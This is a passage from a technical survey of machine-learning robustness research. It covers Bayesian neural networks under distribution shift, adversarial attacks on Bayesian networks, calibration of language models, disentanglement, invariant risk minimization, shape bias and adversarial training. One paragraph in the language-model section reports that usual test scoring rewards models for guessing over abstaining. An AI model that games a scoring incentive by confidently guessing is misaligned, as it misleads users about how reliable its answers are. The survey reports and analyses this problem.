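Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, found out why. In MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, many pixels near the edge are black in every training image. A black pixel has the value 0, so the weight attached to it is multiplied by 0 and doesn't affect predictions on the training images, which therefore contain no information about that weight. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for this weight is the same as its prior,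 and each sampled network has a random value for it.

This is harmless only while the pixel stays black. Suppose fog brightens 100 such pixels to 0.5, and the prior gives each weight a variance of 1/5. The fog then adds random noise to the input of each first-layer unit, with variance 100 × 0.5² × 1/5 = 5, or a standard deviation of about 2.2. If the useful signal is about 1, that is enough noise to obscure it.

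Averaging over many sampled networks doesn't cancel the disturbance. In a linear model it would, because the random weights average to zero. But a ReLU passes on only positive values, so a unit whose output should be 0 has an average output of about 0.9 in this example, and later layers receive a false signal.

Ordinary training with weight decay shrinks the weights on black pixels almost to zero, since they do nothing to reduce the loss, so the network ignores the fog. Each member of a deep ensemble is trained this way, which makes their average robust too. The Bayesian average reflects more accurately what the data leave undetermined, but ignoring the pixels works better in this case.

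Black pixels are the simplest example. Izmailov and colleagues prove that the problem arises whenever some weighted sum of the inputs is constant throughout the training data. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are so similar that many such sums barely vary, and for a convolutional network the relevant inputs are the small patches that its filters process. The theory predicts that noise should do the most damage, because it breaks these regularities, while rotating or shearing an image should do less. The experiments matched this prediction. When the researchers added noise to digits only along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least, the Bayesian average performed worse, while the ordinary network's performance hardly changed. With noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation, the two performed about equally well.

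Bayesian averaging can lose much of its accuracy on corrupted images. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the near-exact Bayesian average scored more than five points higher than an ordinary network, but on strongly pixelated ones it scored 44% and the ordinary network 69%. In one test with fogged digits, its accuracy fell to the level of random guessing, while an ensemble stayed above 90%.

One remedy based on this diagnosis is a new prior that gives first-layer weights little variance in directions where the training inputs don't vary, so that sampled networks ignore those directions too. It uses the training images but not their labels. The prior made the Bayesian average competitive with ensembles on many corruptions, though it still did worse than an ordinary network on images with altered contrast. This experiment is strong evidence for the explanation because it changed the suspected cause directly.

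Whether averaging helps under distribution shift therefore depends on the method. Ensembles, dropout and some crude approximations have improved calibration on corrupted images. But a faithful posterior with a standard prior can reduce accuracy on the same kind of image, so being more Bayesian can't be what makes the cruder methods robust.

### Priors and approximations in 2026

Seth Nabarro and colleagues reported in 2022 that the cold posterior effect can persist even when the Bayesian model accounts for augmentation properly, so the cause remained unsettled. In *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (November 2026), Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin examined two other possible causes, the prior and the approximation. They trained networks on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, without augmentation, and compared seven approximations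 and four families of prior at temperatures from 1 down to one ten-millionth. Some of these priors allow very large weights much more often than a Gaussian does.

The choice of prior family made almost no difference. Earlier experiments by Vincent Fortuin and colleagues had found that priors allowing larger weights improved predictions and weakened the effect, but their sampling took much more computation. A cruder approximation may hide such differences between priors.

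The choice of approximation mattered much more. Mean-field methods, including Bayes by Backprop, were the weakest overall and improved markedly with cooling. The Laplace approximation gave more mixed results. The strongest methods, which are closely related to deep ensembles, train a group of networks and push them to stay different from one another. Their results changed less with temperature.

James Odgers and colleagues, also in 2026, offered an explanation for the mean-field methods, which can be illustrated with two weights. Suppose that a score is the sum of the weights, and that the data fix the sum well but the individual weights poorly. Each weight might have a variance of 0.53 while their sum has a variance of only 0.105, because one tends to be high when the other is low. A mean-field method can't represent this correlation. Its best fit gives each weight a variance of 0.1, which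 is too low, and the score a variance of 0.2, which is about twice the correct value. Cooling to T = 0.53 corrects the score's variance but makes the weights' variances even less accurate.

Cold posteriors seem to have several causes, and in mean-field methods cooling partly corrects for the approximation. Cheng and colleagues advise practitioners to choose the approximation first, then tune the temperature, and choose the family of prior last. They searched a small range of training settings and selected for accuracy rather than calibration, which may have put some methods at a disadvantage. They also kept the scale of each prior fixed, so the result concerns the usual simple priors. The redesigned prior for the black-pixel problem shows that a prior can matter a great deal when it addresses a known fault.

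### Inherent robustness to attack

The boldest extension of the Bayesian claim was that these networks resist adversarial examples without any special training. The argument was plausible, since networks that fit the training data should disagree about an adversarial example that lies away from the real data, and their disagreement should make it detectable. In 2018 Lewis Smith and Yarin Gal reported evidence that the uncertainty from Monte Carlo dropout could help detect attacks on a classifier of cats and dogs. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had already defeated an earlier dropout-based detector in 2017.

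Ginevra Carbone and colleagues went further in 2020 by proving that, with unlimited data and a large enough network, the gradients an attacker would follow cancel out when averaged over the posterior. They also reported experiments in which Bayesian networks withstood standard attacks. Other groups published similar findings, and some later papers treated the inherent robustness of Bayesian networks as well known.

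The theorem is correct, but it describes a limit that no real network reaches, and it concerns attacks that follow gradients. Such an attack can fail even when an adversarial example exists, as the linear classifier with tripled weights showed. Most of the evidence therefore had to come from experiments.

In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) re-examined the published code behind Smith and Gal's detection result, the classification results of Carbone's group, and two later papers. They found implementation errors, and after they fixed them, the evidence of inherent robustness disappeared in every case.

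It is easy to run a weak attack on a Bayesian neural network by accident, because there are two ways to combine its sampled networks. The attack should raise the loss of their average prediction, because that determines the model's answer. Some studies instead average the gradients of the separate networks' losses. Suppose one sampled network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. Both count equally in the average prediction, but the gradient of the logarithmic loss is inversely proportional to the probability, so averaging the loss gradients gives nine times as much weight to the network that is already wrong. This wasted effort alone can make the attack fail.

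Feng and colleagues then trained their own networks on MNIST, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. They used four kinds of inference, including Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, so a poor approximation to the posterior can't explain the results. Fairly simple attacks made the accuracy of all the networks collapse, and the networks' uncertainty failed to identify the adversarial examples even when the attacker had not tried to keep it low.

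They also found a new weakness in the way Bayesian uncertainty is often used to reject foreign inputs, such as a picture of a shoe shown to a digit classifier. Small perturbations made the networks reject mostly genuine digits instead, so an attacker could use the safety mechanism itself to stop a system from working.

The claim that Bayesian methods are inherently robust has not held up. Feng and colleagues regard adversarial training as the only empirical defence that has continued to work over time. Researchers can combine it with Bayesian methods, but they then need separate evidence that the combination is robust.

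### Language models

A language model produces a probability for each possible next token, a word or part of a word. On multiple-choice questions, researchers can measure its calibration as they would an image classifier's, using the probability it gives the letter it chooses. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 in its 2023 technical report, using a set of exam questions. The model was well calibrated after its initial training on text, but much less so after the further training that turned it into an assistant. A distribution over weights doesn't directly address a loss of calibration caused by later training.

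Bayesian variants have helped most in fine-tuning, where a large model learns from a small dataset and easily becomes overconfident. In 2023 Adam Yang and colleagues applied the Laplace approximation to the small set of weights that LoRA adds, which considerably improved the calibration of a model with seven billion weights on multiple-choice questions. For training from scratch, Yuesong Shen and colleagues reported in 2024 that IVON, a newer mean-field method, matched or beat standard training on GPT-2, an older and much smaller language model, with nearly the same amount of computation. IVON was among the weakest methods in the image experiments of Cheng and colleagues, so its success may not carry over to other kinds of tasks.

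Assistants usually answer in sentences, and the probability a model assigns to a sentence is not the probability that it is true, since the same fact can be worded in many ways. Test scoring can also encourage guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right then scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and zero by abstaining. If the test deducted one point for a wrong answer, the same guess would average −0.4 points, so abstaining would be better. A Bayesian posterior might estimate the 30% more accurately, but under the usual scoring even a model with an exact estimate would score higher by guessing.

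## Disentanglement, invariance and shape bias, from 2017 onwards

Since 2017, three other research programmes have tried to control which information a network uses, whereas researchers can define a flat minimum, a small Lipschitz constant or a Bayesian posterior without knowing what the network's inputs mean. Disentanglement gives each real factor behind the data, such as an object's size or colour, its own internal variable. Invariance keeps only the patterns that hold across several sets of training data. Shape bias makes an image classifier rely more on outlines than on surface texture. Supporters of all three expected better performance under distribution shift, and usually other benefits too.

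### Disentanglement

Supporters expected a disentangled representation to be easy to interpret, to transfer to new tasks, and to let a model learn those tasks from fewer labelled examples. Some also hoped for fairer decisions, since a user could ignore a variable that encoded a sensitive trait.

The best-known method is the β-VAE, which Irina Higgins and colleagues introduced in 2017. It modifies the variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder turns each image x into a few latent variables z and a decoder rebuilds the image from them. Training maximizes

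E[log p(x|z)] − β × KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term is higher when the reconstruction is more accurate. In the second term, q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution over latent variables for an image x, and p(z) is a fixed prior in which the variables are independent standard Gaussians. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from p. With β = 1, this is the objective of the ordinary variational autoencoder.

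For one latent variable with mean m and standard deviation s, the divergence is ½(m² + s² − 1 − ln s²). A variable that carries no information about the image has m = 0 and s = 1, and adds no penalty. A variable with m = 1 and s = 0.1 adds a penalty of about 2.3, or 9.2 if β is 4, so using it improves the overall objective only if it improves the reconstruction term by more than that. Higgins's group hoped that a β above 1 would push the network to use one variable for each real factor.

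Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that unlabelled data alone can't identify the factors. For example, suppose images vary in size, z₁, and brightness, z₂, which are independent standard Gaussians. Then u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 are also independent standard Gaussians. A decoder given u₁ and u₂ can recover size and brightness and draw exactly the same images, equally often, but a change in size alone alters both u₁ and u₂.

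No number of unlabelled images can provide evidence for one code over the other, because both predict the same images. The theorem extends this to any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density, and shows that infinitely many fully entangled alternatives exist. The result resembles the reparametrization objection to flatness, in which the internal description also changes while everything observable stays the same. A method may still succeed in practice because it has a built-in preference that happens to suit the data, but researchers then have to say what that preference is.

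Locatello and colleagues then tested whether existing methods had such a preference. They trained more than 12,000 models using six methods, six regularization strengths for each method and 50 random seeds, on seven datasets of simple images. They scored each model with six measures of disentanglement, which need the true factors as labels. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in scores. Method and strength together explained 59%. The rest came from the random seed, which often affected scores enough for a model with a bad setting to outscore one with a good setting.

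This matters more because none of the label-free scores they tried reliably identified the good runs. They also tried choosing a setting on one dataset and using it on another. The chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly chosen model 59.3% of the time when they kept the same measure of disentanglement, and 54.9% of the time when they changed the measure too.

To test whether disentangled codes make it possible to learn from fewer examples, they trained simple classifiers to recover the true factors from each code. They then divided the accuracy with 100 labelled examples by the accuracy with 10,000. Codes with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have a higher ratio. On some datasets, classifiers trained on higher-scoring codes were more accurate overall, but the scores may partly measure how much information a code contains. Since the methods rarely produced well-disentangled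 codes, the experiment is weak evidence about what such codes could do. It also did not test interpretability or fairness.

### New combinations of familiar factors

A model that represents size and shape with separate variables should be able to handle large squares after training on small squares and large circles. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) tests this by removing some pairs of values from the training data, while keeping each value in other pairs, and checking whether a classifier trained on the model's codes recognizes the missing pairs. This should be easy with a disentangled code, because each variable takes only familiar values.

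Even perfect disentanglement is not sufficient for generalizing to new combinations of factors, because the rest of the network may not keep the factors separate. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) supplied image-generating networks with fully disentangled variables, so the difficulty of finding the factors could not affect the result. The networks still often failed on new combinations. Their later layers mixed the factors together again and memorized the training images, and when asked for a new combination, the networks superimposed memorized images. Performance improved when the architecture or a specially chosen dataset forced the network to turn each factor into a pattern in pixel space early on.

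Factors that interact are harder still. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) cites 2024 work in which highly disentangled models failed on new combinations when the effect of one factor depended on another. But *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning* (2026) reports a clear benefit from disentanglement in a more favourable setting. Its networks learned several labelled tasks at once through a bottleneck in which units compete and only the winner in each group stays active. Classifiers trained on the resulting code generalized better than those trained on the entangled input, especially on pairs of values missing from training. This result is compatible with the impossibility theorem because the labels supply information that unlabelled data lack.

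*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) concludes that if a model generalizes from some combinations of factors to the rest, the factors must contribute to its internal code additively and along perpendicular directions. This condition is necessary, so a model could meet it and still fail to generalize. It is also weaker than requiring each factor to have its own variable. Rotating the whole code, as in the example of size and brightness, leaves the directions perpendicular, so the kind of entanglement in that example need not prevent generalization.

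The original claim, that a model could find the factors without labels and would then learn and transfer better, has not held up. Researchers now usually pursue narrower aims with some supervision. *Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Slavutsky, Beker and colleagues, 2025) separates what is shared across known conditions, such as different patients or treatments, from what is specific to each, and applies this to gene activity in single cells. Work on the wider goal of splitting a network's representation into parts that people can name has mostly moved to sparse autoencoders.

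### Invariant risk minimization

Invariance programmes aim only to separate reliable patterns from unreliable ones, not to produce a full list of factors. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cows, mostly in green pastures, and camels, mostly in deserts. The classifier can do well by recognizing the landscape, but then fail on a cow on a beach. If the photographs come from two countries, and 80% of the cows stand on grass in one and 90% in the other, the difference shows that the link between cows and grass is unstable. Ordinary training loses this information because it pools the photographs.

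Their method, IRM, keeps such sets separate as "environments" and searches for an internal representation on which the same final classifier is the best possible one in every environment.

A numerical example shows what this excludes. Suppose an outcome Y is a cause X₁ plus noise, and X₂ is an effect of Y, equal to Y plus noise of variance 1. In environment A, X₁ and the noise in Y both have variance 10, and in environment B both have variance 20. The best prediction from both inputs is 0.09X₁ + 0.91X₂ in A and 0.05X₁ + 0.95X₂ in B. The best prediction from X₁ alone is X₁ in both, so IRM should keep X₁ and discard X₂. Discarding X₂ loses some accuracy in both environments, but if someone later fixes X₂ at a million, a rule that uses X₂ will be far off, while the rule based on X₁ will work as before.

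Searching for such a representation directly is too hard, because every candidate requires a separate search for the best classifier in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a practical version, IRMv1, which minimizes

Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ × ‖∇Rₑ(w·Φ)‖² ].

Here Φ is the network's output, Rₑ is its average loss in environment e, and w is a number that multiplies all the outputs. The gradient, taken with respect to w at w = 1, is zero when no slight rescaling of the outputs would reduce the loss in that environment. Temperature scaling rescales a classifier's outputs in the same way, so the penalty in effect requires one temperature to suit every environment. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty.

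The penalty is weaker than the definition it replaces. Suppose a network outputs 1 for half its inputs and 0.5 for the other half. The true averages for the two halves are 1 and 0.5 in one environment, and 0.8 and 0.9 in another. With squared error, the penalty is zero in both environments, although the network ranks the two halves in the wrong order in the second. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledged this gap and expected the ordinary loss to rule out most such solutions.

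### The coloured digits

Their main demonstration used handwritten digits coloured red or green. The task was to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape could predict at most 75% of them. Colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test environment.

| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
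|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

IRM closed most of the gap, though nobody had specified that colour was the problem, but it needed careful tuning. *Fishr* (2021), which proposed a related method, lists the settings used for IRM's result. They came from a random search of 50 trials and included a penalty weight λ of about 91,257. Such settings are hard to choose because the usual method, picking the model with the highest accuracy on held-out training data, would here favour the colour-based model (87.4%) over IRM (70.8%).

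For linear representations, Arjovsky and colleagues proved that invariance in the training environments carries over to all others if the training environments are varied and numerous enough. With d inputs and a representation of rank r (roughly, one that keeps r independent quantities), the proof requires more than d − r + d/r training environments. For 10 inputs, that is more than 7 at rank 5 and more than 19 at rank 1. They could not prove a similar result for the nonlinear networks that people use.

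Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues filled much of that gap in 2020, mostly with negative results. In their linear model, IRM needs more training environments than there are unreliable features. Otherwise, a predictor that uses unreliable features can satisfy IRM's constraint and have a lower loss than the predictor IRM is meant to find. For nonlinear networks, they constructed a predictor that nearly satisfies the objective but behaves like an ordinarily trained one on data sufficiently unlike the training data. The penalty constrains the network only where there are training examples, so IRM can fail under the large shifts it was meant to handle.

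Even the coloured digits turned out to be fragile evidence. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) swapped the two features, so that colour was reliable and the digit's shape was not. In principle, the swap should make no difference to a method that selects features for their invariance, but IRMv1 failed most clearly in the swapped version. Part of its original success may therefore have depended on how a network happens to process shapes and colours.

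### DomainBed

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) was the most influential test of such methods. Both authors had helped to invent IRM. The paper introduced DomainBed, a common set of experiments for models that must work in an environment absent from training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine methods on seven image datasets, including the coloured digits, photographs from wildlife cameras, and collections that mix photographs with drawings or paintings. Each method got 20 random trials to find good settings. They repeated the study three times and trained 45,900 networks in all.

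"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization", which introduced the DomainBed benchmark, found that carefully tuned ordinary training on the pooled data matched the state of the art. On four datasets, ordinary training beat the best published results by between 0.8 and 2.0 points. That comparison favours ordinary training, because earlier studies had mostly used smaller networks on some of these datasets, and DomainBed used stronger augmentation on the photographs. The comparison within DomainBed is fairer because every method had the same networks and augmentation, and ordinary training was still hard to beat.

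They also argued that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings without seeing the test environment. Earlier papers had often left this out, so some of their gains may have come from tuning on the test data.

A defender of IRM can reply that most of DomainBed doesn't have the problem IRM was designed to fix. In every dataset except the coloured digits, the images change between environments, but the right label for a given image probably does not. Arjovsky and colleagues had themselves suggested that ordinary training should do well when people label images by looking at them, because the link between image and label is then stable. IRM might matter more when the label comes from another source, such as a biopsy result that a model predicts from an X-ray. This defence makes the promise much narrower than general protection against distribution shift, and leaves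 the broader claim unsupported.

Later work has mostly confirmed DomainBed's result. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) notes that others found the same pattern on WILDS, a benchmark of shifts from practical applications, and in federated learning, where the training data stay on many separate devices. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) calls the result pivotal and extends the question to models that combine several kinds of input. Researchers still develop IRM, and *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) reports that its IRM variants were the most accurate of the methods it compared on a ten-digit, three-colour version of the task, and were effective on photographs of animals and vehicles in varying surroundings. Many methods had similar results on a few datasets before DomainBed.

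IRM's most useful legacy may be the practice of recording where data came from instead of shuffling it all together. Arjovsky and colleagues also suggested treating groups of people as environments, so that the same classifier would be best for every group. The warnings about too few environments apply especially to this kind of fairness, because a dataset may record only two or three groups.

### Texture and shape

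In the third programme, researchers named the unreliable feature, texture, in advance. For *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made 1,280 images in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They used style transfer, which repaints one image in the style of another. Shape bias is the percentage of answers that match the shape, out of those that match either the shape or the texture. It was 95.9% for people and 22.1% for ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network.

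They then repainted every ImageNet training photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these stylized images had a shape bias of 81%. It also performed better than the ordinary network on almost every distortion they tried, apart from blurring, although it had seen none of them in training. Training on stylized and ordinary images together reduced the error score on a standard set of corruptions from 76.7 to 69.3. After further training on ordinary images, the jointly trained network was slightly more accurate on ImageNet than the ordinary one, at 76.7% against 76.1%, and better at locating objects.

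The paper's full title adds that "increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness". The proposed mechanism is plausible, because noise, rain and snow disturb textures more than outlines. But stylizing the images both raised shape bias and exposed the network to much more varied images.

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) separated the two in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* They trained 18-layer networks on 20 ImageNet classes, adding different kinds of altered image to the ordinary photographs. Some were edge maps, which are texture-free line drawings that a program extracts from photographs, and others were stylized. All the networks classified about 87% of clean images correctly. The table gives the number of shape-based answers on 100 images with conflicting cues, and the average accuracy over 15 kinds of corruption.

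| Added training images | Style transfer | Shape answers | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 11 | 64.7% |
| Stylized photographs | yes | 34 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | no | 46 | 62.0% |
| Stylized edge maps | yes | 55 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps and stylized photographs | yes | 62 | 71.6% |
| Stylized edge maps blended with photographs | yes | 22 | 79.0% |

Training with edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers but slightly lowered accuracy on corrupted images. The most robust network gave fewer shape answers than any other network trained with added images. Robustness was more closely related to style transfer. Every network trained with style transfer scored above 71% on corrupted images, while the two trained without it scored below 65%. Repainting photographs in the style of other photographs worked nearly as well as using paintings. Mummadi and colleagues concluded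 that style transfer helps because it is strong data augmentation, and that shape bias is a byproduct. They found the same with 200 classes and with deeper networks.

Another of their experiments suggests that ordinary networks already contain robust features but give them little weight. They took a network trained on ordinary photographs and adjusted only the scaling parameters of its normalization layers, using images with one type of corruption. When that corruption was blur, accuracy on blurred images rose from 43.0% to 77.3%. The method is not a practical defence, because it uses the corruption in training, but the result shows that the network had little need to learn new features.

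In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) extended the test to 48 networks with the same ResNet-50 architecture but different training. Accuracy on ordinary test images fell steadily as shape bias rose, contrary to the claim in the original paper's title. Shape bias also didn't predict performance across corruptions, sketches and adversarial attacks taken together, and adversarially trained networks often followed a different trend from the rest. These are only correlations, but because the architecture was fixed, they are harder to attribute to differences between designs.

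### What the shape score measures

Since 2025, several groups have questioned how shape bias is measured. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) points out that the images with conflicting shape and texture have the texture on the background as well as the object, which gives the texture class more evidence. The human volunteers answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape.

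Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. When they smoothed away texture, a standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy. When they cut the image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the overall outline, the network kept 83%. With a 6-by-6 grid, which also breaks up smaller parts, it kept 28%, while people kept 76%. This suggests that the network depends mainly on local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel. The same architecture kept 62% with a modern training recipe, so the weakness is not built into the design.

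Another problem, identified by Kim, Lee and colleagues in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026), is that shape bias is a ratio, so a model that recognizes 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognizes 80% and 20%. A model's score can therefore rise simply because it has become worse at recognizing textures. When convolutional networks could choose from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, they recognized the shape in just 4% of the conflicting pictures and the texture in 21%. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing texture from the background raises the scores of ordinary models by about as much as training on stylized images does, without any change to the models.

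These criticisms weaken the original claim that networks rely too little on shape, but they also complicate the case against making them rely on it more. If the score is a poor measure of shape processing, Mummadi's edge-map network may not have processed shape as people do, and its lack of robustness is weaker evidence about whether doing so helps.

### Training on an infant's view

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) provide the best recent evidence for the shape programme in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*. They altered training images to mimic how human sight develops from birth to age 25, starting with images that were blurred, nearly colourless and low in contrast detail, and gradually making them normal. On a dataset of 1.5 million images, one version of this training raised shape bias from 0.34 to 0.90, close to the human range. A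 milder version reached 0.70 and was also more accurate than ordinary training, at 65.0% against 63.0%.

They also tested whether networks could recognize abstract shapes hidden in the layout of natural scenes. Their most shape-biased network found 36.2% of the shapes, against 8.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 14.3% for one trained on stylized images. Stylized training had therefore produced a high shape bias without much ability to recognize overall form. The new networks were about twice as accurate as ordinary ones under severe noise, blur and weather effects. Under a standard gradient-based attack at the highest strength tested, accuracy rose from 11% to 39%.

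This reopens the question that Mummadi and colleagues had seemed to settle but doesn't answer it, because the new training changes the images as well as the shape bias. Augmentation therefore remains a possible explanation. The gain on blurred images is unsurprising, since the networks trained on blurred images, but the gains under noise and snow are more impressive. When Lu and colleagues simulated each aspect of development separately, reduced contrast sensitivity raised shape bias the most and also contributed most to robustness. This fits a causal link between shape bias and robustness, but it would equally follow if reduced contrast sensitivity were simply the most useful augmentation.

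One of their control experiments suggests a way to tell the two explanations apart. A network trained on the same range of altered images in random order, instead of in order of age, had a lower shape bias. If shape bias causes robustness, the network trained in order of age should also be more robust than the one trained in random order. If the variety of images causes it, the two should be about equally robust.

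Other recent papers differ in how much they claim for shape bias. *Learning More by Seeing Less* (2025) trained networks on line drawings before photographs and reported that the resulting shape bias "likely contributes" to their better robustness and generalization. *The Shape of Events* (2026) also raised shape bias substantially but described the result only as a shift in preference towards shape, because a model that prefers shape when shape and texture conflict may still depend on texture when they agree.

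## Adversarial training and interpretable features, from 2018 to 2026

Unlike shape-bias training, adversarial training does not need someone to name the unreliable feature in advance, because an attack finds the changes that mislead the network. Researchers developed it as a defence, but from 2018 they noticed that the resulting networks also seemed easier to understand. This led to the claim that a single fix, making a network robust to adversarial examples, would also make its features readable and more useful for new tasks.

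### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as a single formula:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y its label, θ the network's weights and L the loss. S is the set of perturbations δ the attacker may use. The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the images the attack produces. S usually lets every colour value change by up to a fixed amount, such as 8/255. Most Lipschitz certificates instead use a limit on the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation.

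For a linear classifier, the inner maximum can be computed exactly. With weights (3, 4) and input (1, 1), the score is 7. An attacker who can change each coordinate of the input by up to 0.5 subtracts 0.5 from both, which lowers the score by 0.5 × (3 + 4), to 3.5. An attacker with a Euclidean limit of 0.5 can lower it only by 0.5 × 5, where 5 is the length of the weight vector, to 4.5. Adversarial training computes the loss from the lowered score.

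Deep networks have no such formula, so Mądry and colleagues approximated the maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD repeatedly moves the image a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and brings it back to the nearest allowed image whenever it leaves S. PGD could get stuck at a weak attack, so they ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The end points were far apart, but their losses were nearly equal. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, so a network trained against PGD should resist those attacks too.

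"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" (2018) reported a CIFAR-10 network that classified 46% of images correctly under the paper's strongest attacks. It also found that a network needs considerably more capacity to resist attacks than to classify clean images, because the decision boundary it has to learn is more complicated.

A low value of the formula would guarantee robustness to every perturbation in S. Brau and colleagues point out that training doesn't provide that guarantee, because PGD may miss the worst perturbation. The true worst-case loss can be higher than the loss training minimizes, and researchers can measure the network's robustness only with the attacks they have.

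### Why it outlasted rival defences

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences without formal guarantees of robustness that a leading conference had accepted in 2018. Seven relied on depriving the attacker of a useful gradient. Some contained steps with no usable gradient, some added randomness, and some ran computations so long that the gradient vanished or exploded. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

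The workarounds were simple. If a defence first cleans the image with a program that has no gradient, the attacker runs the program as usual but computes the gradient as if the program had left the image unchanged. This is accurate enough because a cleaning program has to leave most of an image alone. If a defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. These attacks reduced four of the seven defences to 0% accuracy, measured without the adversarial training that some had added.

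Mądry's network kept 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training doesn't hide the gradient, so an attack that follows the gradient is a fair test. Mądry and colleagues had checked for the usual signs of a hidden gradient. When the gradient isn't hidden, for example, an attack with many steps should beat an attack with one, and a large enough perturbation should always succeed.

Adversarial training protects mostly against the kind of perturbation used in training. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (Ganz, Kawar and Elad, 2022) reports results for a network trained against perturbations of Euclidean length 0.5. The network kept 60.8% accuracy at that length, but only 18.8% at length 1 and 19.6% when each colour value could change by 8/255.

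### Readable gradients

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) displayed the input gradients of ordinary and adversarially trained networks as images. The ordinary networks' gradients looked like noise. The robust networks' gradients followed edges and other visible parts of the object, with no processing beyond scaling and clipping. The paper also tested attacks that changed the input images much more than any used in training. Images altered to fool the ordinary network became noisier, while those altered to fool the robust network began to look like members of another class.

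They reasoned that people ignore tiny changes to pixels, so a network that must also ignore them will rely on features closer to the ones people use. They judged the pictures by eye and described the experiments as "only exploratory". Other methods can also produce the effect. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) found it under randomized smoothing in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, and networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 have shown something similar.

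Tsipras and colleagues also constructed a problem in which robust and ordinary classifiers must use different features. Suppose the label is +1 or −1, and one strong input equals the label 95% of the time. Each of 10,000 weak inputs equals 0.03 times the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging the weak inputs reduces the noise to 0.01, so a classifier that uses the average is right 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who shifts every weak input by 0.06 reverses the sign of the average, and accuracy falls to 0.1%. A shift of that size can't reverse the strong input, so a classifier that uses only this input is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

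They proved that any classifier with at least 99% ordinary accuracy on this problem has at most 19% accuracy under attack, however much data it learns from. The theorem doesn't show that photographs have the same structure. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes similar problems in which one classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but ordinary training fails to find it.

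### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether ordinary image datasets contain anything like the weak inputs. They defined a feature as useful if it correlates with the correct label, and as robust if that correlation remains after the worst allowed perturbation.

The best-known experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (2019) trains a network on images whose labels look wrong. For each CIFAR-10 training image, the researchers picked a class at random and added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network choose that class. They then relabelled the image with that class, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these images classified 63.3% of normal test images correctly, where guessing would give 10%. On a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes, the same method reached 87.9%, compared with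 96.6% for ordinary training.

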